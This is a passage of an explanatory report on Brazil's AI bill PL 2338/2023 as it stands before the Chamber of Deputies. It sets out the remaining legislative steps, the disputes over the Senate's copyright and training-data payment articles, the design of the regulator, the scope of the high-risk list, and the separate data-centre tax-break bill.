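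The full Chamber went further with a bill on competition in digital markets, PL 4675/25. On 17 November Motta said the vote would probably take place the following week (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). The deputies finished voting on the bill on 3 December and sent it to the Senate (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*).

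The bill creates a new department in Cade, the competition authority, to examine whether large digital companies need special obligations. Cade's tribunal would make the final decisions. The deputies rejected several amendments that would have limited these powers, including one by Adriana Ventura to make the list of possible obligations exhaustive.

The vote shows that the Chamber could still pass a disputed technology bill after the elections. But this one was easier to advance because it came from the government and began in the Chamber. The deputies will have the last word on it, so Motta had less reason to seek a deal with the senators first.

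### The remaining steps

PL 2338/2023 still has to pass through these stages:

1. Ribeiro presents his report, with a substitute text if he wants changes.
2. The special committee debates the report and votes on it. Members can ask for extra time to study it.
3. The full house votes. The committee cannot approve the bill on its own, because the full Senate has already voted on it.
4. If the deputies have amended the text, it returns to the Senate before it goes to the president.
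5. The president signs the bill or vetoes all or part of it within fifteen working days. Congress can override a veto.

Under urgency rules, the bill could skip the committee vote, but Ribeiro would still have to deliver a report and the full Chamber would have to approve a text. The ordinary sittings of 2026 end on 22 December, less than three weeks after the vote on digital markets. A Chamber vote in that time would probably also require a deal with the Senate, so the bill is likely to carry over to the next legislature.

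Under the Chamber's rules, a special committee ends when the legislature does, even if its work is unfinished. The Chamber also shelves many pending bills at that point, but not those that came from the Senate. PL 2338/2023 will therefore remain before the Chamber without a new Senate vote.

The new deputies take office on 1 February 2027 and elect a president of the Chamber, because Motta's two-year term also ends then. The president can create another special committee, send the bill to standing committees or seek a majority for urgency. Ribeiro and Canziani could return to their posts only if they are re-elected as deputies in October 2026 and the parties agree to reappoint them. A different rapporteur could use the record of the 2025 hearings, but would not have to adopt Ribeiro's draft.

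## Which changes to the Senate's text are proposed, and by whom?

Aguinaldo Ribeiro appears not to have published a draft or substitute text, so there is no Chamber version to compare with the Senate's. The most detailed proposals come from the federal government, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and Ribeiro does not have to adopt any of them. They mainly concern payment for works used to train AI, the regulator's powers and which uses count as high-risk. Ribeiro has ruled out adding tax breaks for data centres.

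### What Ribeiro and the deputies have put forward

Ribeiro's report was still pending on 3 August 2026, when the Social Communication Council, which advises Congress on the media, held a hearing on the bill. The council's president, Patrícia Blanco, said it was waiting for the report, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

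Ribeiro's public statements give few clues about its content. He defended a "living law" at a forum in Lisbon, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests rules that can change with the technology. The Senate's text already lets regulators add to the list of high-risk uses, and it is unclear whether he wants more flexibility.

Deputies can also seek changes through the bills attached to PL 2338/2023, but attachment does not mean that Ribeiro or the committee supports them.

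### The Senate's copyright rules

Gandelman (2026), in *Indicação 76/2026*, reproduces the five copyright articles in full:

- **Article 62:** Developers must publish a summary of the protected content they used, subject to trade secrecy.
- **Article 63:** Research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries may mine texts and data for AI research without infringing copyright. They need lawful access and a non-commercial purpose, and must not harm the owners' economic interests. Institutions controlled by companies that supply AI do not qualify.
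- **Article 64:** In all other cases, owners can prohibit the use of their works. If they do so after training has taken place, the company can still owe them damages.
- **Article 65:** Companies must pay for the works they use in mining, training or development. Owners can negotiate collectively or individually, and can also allow free use.
- **Article 66:** AI systems that use people's images or voices must respect their personality rights under the Civil Code.

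Article 65 limits payment to owners who live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. A developer might therefore have to pay for a Brazilian novel but not for a foreign one, which would give it a reason to train on foreign works. Foreign owners could apparently still refuse permission under article 64.

### Should the Chamber delete or narrow them?

Gandelman chairs the copyright commission of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers. On 8 July 2026 she wrote that the Chamber was discussing whether to delete all or part of these articles, but she did not say who had proposed this. She argued that deletion could endanger rights guaranteed by the Constitution and international treaties.

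Deletion would not make unlicensed training legal, because Brazil's existing copyright law would still apply. Marcos Alves de Souza, the culture ministry's secretary for copyright, told the council that such training already violates at least seven provisions of that law. This is the government's reading, which companies could contest in court. Deletion would also remove the exception for research institutions. Luca Schirru, a specialist at Ibict, a federal institute for scientific information, told the same hearing that Brazil's copyright law was already among the world's most restrictive for research.

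Dora Kaufman, who studies the social effects of AI, told the committee on 16 September 2025 that the articles as written could mean the death of generative AI in Brazil, according to *Informação Técnica*, a summary by the Chamber's legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes. She argued that the country needed models trained in Portuguese because foreign systems did not understand its culture in depth.

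Other critics have proposed narrower changes. One would let developers name only the databases they used, because a detailed summary could expose what distinguishes a small company from its competitors. Another would extend the data-mining exception to businesses, which would largely remove the duty to pay, since mining is a stage in training commercial models.

In *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023*, Dante Cid, president of the book publishers' union SNEL, told the committee that licensing was feasible and necessary, and pointed out that several AI companies were already approaching publishers for licences. But this shows only that some companies can license some catalogues. Schirru observed that existing deals mostly involve large media groups and large AI companies, and leave out independent journalists and many individual authors.

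Others take a middle position. Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, set out two aims in the presentation *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*: to pay authors fairly when companies exploit generative AI commercially, and to avoid restricting innovation. Schirru also supported payment by large commercial developers, but wanted universities and journalists to be exempt. He said that earlier versions of article 63 covered journalism and that fact-checkers use data mining to find disinformation.

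### What happens if companies train their models abroad?

Sérgio Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), set out the economic objection at the council's hearing, according to the Senate's transcript. He argued that under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the law of the country where an author claims protection governs the claim. A Brazilian author whose work a company uses abroad may therefore have to rely on foreign law. If the foreign law allows training without payment, developers can train a model in that country and sell it in Brazil. Brazil would then lose both the payments and the investment.

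The government's answer is to make payment depend on where the system is sold. Souza presented this as one of several changes that the government had proposed to the Chamber:

| Issue | Senate's copyright articles | Government's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training abroad | No express rule | Payment is due if the system is on the Brazilian market |
| Individual creators | Owners can negotiate collectively or directly | Individuals who own rights cannot waive or transfer their right to payment |
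| Collective management | Optional | Mandatory for individuals and for micro and small companies |
| Commercial use of AI output | Not clearly covered | An explicit licensing rule |
| Refusal of permission | Owners can prohibit use | Online services must provide technical means to refuse, and cannot retaliate |

The market rule would remove much of the advantage of training abroad, at least for companies that want Brazilian customers. It would be harder to enforce, because Brazilian owners would have to find out what a foreign developer had used. Branco also warned that applying Brazilian law abroad could cause problems under international law.

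He also objected that compulsory payment could strengthen the companies that already dominate, because large companies can afford to license big collections but start-ups and non-profits may not be able to. The market rule does not address this objection. He proposed phasing in payment or varying the rules by company size. Schirru likewise complained that the copyright articles, unlike other parts of the bill, did not treat small companies differently. Article 65 does make a company's size a factor in calculating payment, but it sets no exemption or threshold, so a start-up could not know its costs in advance.

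### Would the money reach the creators?

Under Article 65, payment goes to whoever owns the rights, often a publisher or record company rather than the author. Branco argued that authors could then receive nothing for the training and also lose customers to the finished system. The government's plan for a right that individuals cannot waive or transfer is meant to prevent this, but it covers only individuals who own rights, so an author who has already sold them might not benefit.

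Marina Pita, of the presidency's communications secretariat, was less concerned at the same hearing. She argued that if companies that own content prosper, their raw material becomes more valuable and artists benefit too. But if this reliably happened, the government would not need to protect individuals' payments by law.

Schirru proposed a levy on large generative AI companies whose products could replace human work. The money would support public AI infrastructure, cultural projects and a basic income for creative workers. It could reach people outside licensing deals, and the levy would not depend on proving which works a company had used. Such proof can be hard to get when developers train one model on another's output, which obscures the link to the original works.

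Pita replied that a levy could not replace copyright, which is a private right that owners could still enforce in court, though she saw public funding as a possible addition. She preferred to handle copyright payments through collective management, in which an association negotiates for many owners and distributes the money. AI companies would pay in one place, the market would set the price, and the competition authority would watch for abuse. The two disagreed less than it first appeared, because Schirru had also presented his levy as an addition to licences.

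Souza used journalism to argue for the right to refuse. He said some European publishers had disappeared from search rankings after refusing to let AI systems use their content, which is why the government wants to ban retaliation. He also presented figures showing that the share of searches ending without a click rose from 56% in 2024 to almost 69% in May 2025, as Google's AI summaries spread. The figures support his concern about lost traffic, but they do not isolate the effect of AI or show what a fair payment for training would be.

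Branco added that copyright cannot fully solve the problem for newspapers, because it protects the wording of a report but not the facts. An AI system could retell an expensive investigation in new words without copying it. He wanted Congress to discuss the economics of journalism separately.

The government was still campaigning for payment in September. *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado* (Menezes and Souza, 2026), published on the legal news site Jota, described copyright as an input to generative AI that companies should pay for. Some supporters of the copyright articles also want the law to recognise works as a business input, so that companies that pay for them can claim a tax credit. The credit would pass part of the developers' cost to taxpayers.

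### Who should regulate AI?

The Senate's text makes the ANPD coordinator of the SIA and leaves existing regulators in charge of their own sectors. Brasil de Fato reported that the SIA itself would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish only where an economic activity has no regulator.

Kaufman wanted to weaken the central body further. She told the committee that the text did not make the sector agencies' leading role explicit, and that no central body could know enough to regulate so many fields. Under her plan, ministries would regulate the sectors that have no agency. Every two years, the members of the SIA would elect a coordinator to harmonise rules and share good practice.

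Her argument about expertise is strong for medicine or banking, which already have experienced regulators. It is weaker for recruitment software, where a labour ministry would have to build expertise from scratch, as the ANPD would. A coordinator that changed every two years would also struggle to develop its own.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes setting out the procedure for algorithmic impact assessments in the law and removing the sector authorities' power to make rules on it. A company that sells the same product to banks and hospitals would then follow one procedure, but regulators would be less able to adapt it.

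Renan Gaya, a director at the federal management ministry, supported combining sector agencies with central regulation, which is close to the Senate's design. The head of Serpro, the federal data-processing company, asked for a place in the SIA for state technology companies. Serpro has built more than 250 AI solutions and is developing its own language model, so it would help oversee rules that apply to its own products.

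The constitutional objection is more serious. Under article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create executive bodies, and the Supreme Court has extended this rule to laws that change those bodies' duties. A senator proposed PL 2338/2023, which gives new duties to the ANPD and other authorities. The president's signature would not fix this problem, so a court could later strike down the provisions on the SIA. The provisions on affected people's rights and companies' duties would be less open to this challenge, but they would be harder to enforce without a regulator.

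The government's remedy is a complementary bill, reportedly PL 6237/2025 of December 2025, in which the president would propose the SIA. Bills from the president start in the Chamber, so if Congress kept the two bills separate, the deputies would have the final say on the regulator and the senators on the rest of the AI law.

### How broad should the high-risk list be?

Carneiro and Fernandes report that, at the hearing of 16 September 2025, companies and a ministry asked for limits on the Senate's list of high-risk uses and on the criteria for adding to it.

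Jonathan Goudinho of IBM objected that criteria such as "harmful potential" and "reversibility" were too open to interpretation. He wanted minimum standards, with scales of severity or probability, and a requirement to consider the context and how far a company can reduce the risk. He also proposed a safe harbour, under which companies that follow international technical standards would be presumed to comply with the law. Clearer criteria would help small firms, which have fewer lawyers to interpret vague ones. The safe harbour is riskier, because a standard may not cover the harm that a particular use causes.

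Goudinho also questioned who should carry out impact assessments. One customer may use a company's language model in a shop and another may use it for medical diagnosis, and only the customer controls the final use. He wanted developers to supply information so that the customer could make the best possible assessment. This is reasonable for risks that depend on the use, but it could shift work from a large developer to a small clinic that cannot inspect the model.

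The telecoms association Conexis asked for the broadest exemption. Its president, Marcos Ferrari, argued that AI used to manage networks does not affect fundamental rights, even though the networks are critical infrastructure. But his proposed wording would exclude the whole telecoms sector from the law. That goes well beyond his argument, since he accepted that the bill already had suitable rules for telecoms companies as service providers.

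Gaya wanted AI used in decisions about essential services, such as welfare benefits, to count as high-risk only if it was highly autonomous and decisive for an outcome that could restrict someone's rights. In the public sector, he would guarantee human review only for fully automated decisions with significant legal effects. Citizens would get an explanation when an official used AI as a support tool. If an official routinely accepted a system's advice, the system could effectively make the decisions but still count as a support tool. Citizens could still use ordinary administrative appeals.

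In other respects Gaya wanted stricter rules. He proposed making the preliminary risk assessment compulsory, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede also wants, and giving regulators two years to produce a simplified official method for it. The bill requires public bodies to stop using high-risk systems whose risks they cannot reduce, and he wanted to extend this rule to private companies. But he proposed giving small municipalities the flexibility that the bill already offers start-ups.

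Civil society's main objection to narrowing the list is that strong duties achieve little if they apply to few systems. Brasil de Fato published this argument about an earlier Senate draft, warning that companies were seeking more exceptions, as well as limits on adding new uses. The argument applies equally to the changes sought in the Chamber. Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, suggested focusing less on the definition of high risk and more on uses and their consequences. He also called for regular audits of public systems, because machine learning is not fully predictable.

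Data Privacy Brasil asked for protections that would apply whatever the level of risk, including an explicit right for people to object to the use of their personal data for training AI. Brazil's data protection law already contains a right to object, but the group argued that it had little effect when companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta used their users' data by default. The group's proposed wording does not specify what a company must do about a model it has already trained. The group also wanted the exemption for national defence to require due process and respect for the law's principles.

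The cost to small firms remains uncertain. IBM based its case on the number and vagueness of the duties, especially for free and open models, not on a calculated cost of compliance. Ferrari told the committee that telecoms companies invest R$40 billion a year, but that figure is their network spending, not an estimate of what the bill would cost them. The Senate's text provides for simpler rules for start-ups, though Goudinho considered these provisions too generic and dependent on future regulation. Business also has a reason to want a law. FIEMG (2025), a study by the industry federation of Minas Gerais, attributed legal uncertainty to the lack of a specific framework and called for clear rules that promote innovation.

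### Why are the data-centre tax breaks in another bill?

Ribeiro kept the tax incentives out of PL 2338/2023 because the Chamber had already approved them in a separate bill, Redata, which was waiting for a vote in the Senate in June 2026. Sobreira reported that Ribeiro had asked the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, to put Redata to a vote and had asked Pacheco to champion it there.

Ribeiro wanted the incentives approved quickly because an earlier provisional measure on them had expired and he feared that Brazil would lose investment. Adding them to the AI bill would probably have delayed them, since his report on the bill was unfinished and the bill faced several unrelated disputes.

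Almeida saw a benefit in local data centres because they can keep public data under Brazilian law, but he wanted policy to take account of sovereignty and the centres' heavy energy use. Because the incentives are in a separate bill, any conditions on the tax breaks to address these concerns would have to go into Redata or later rules.
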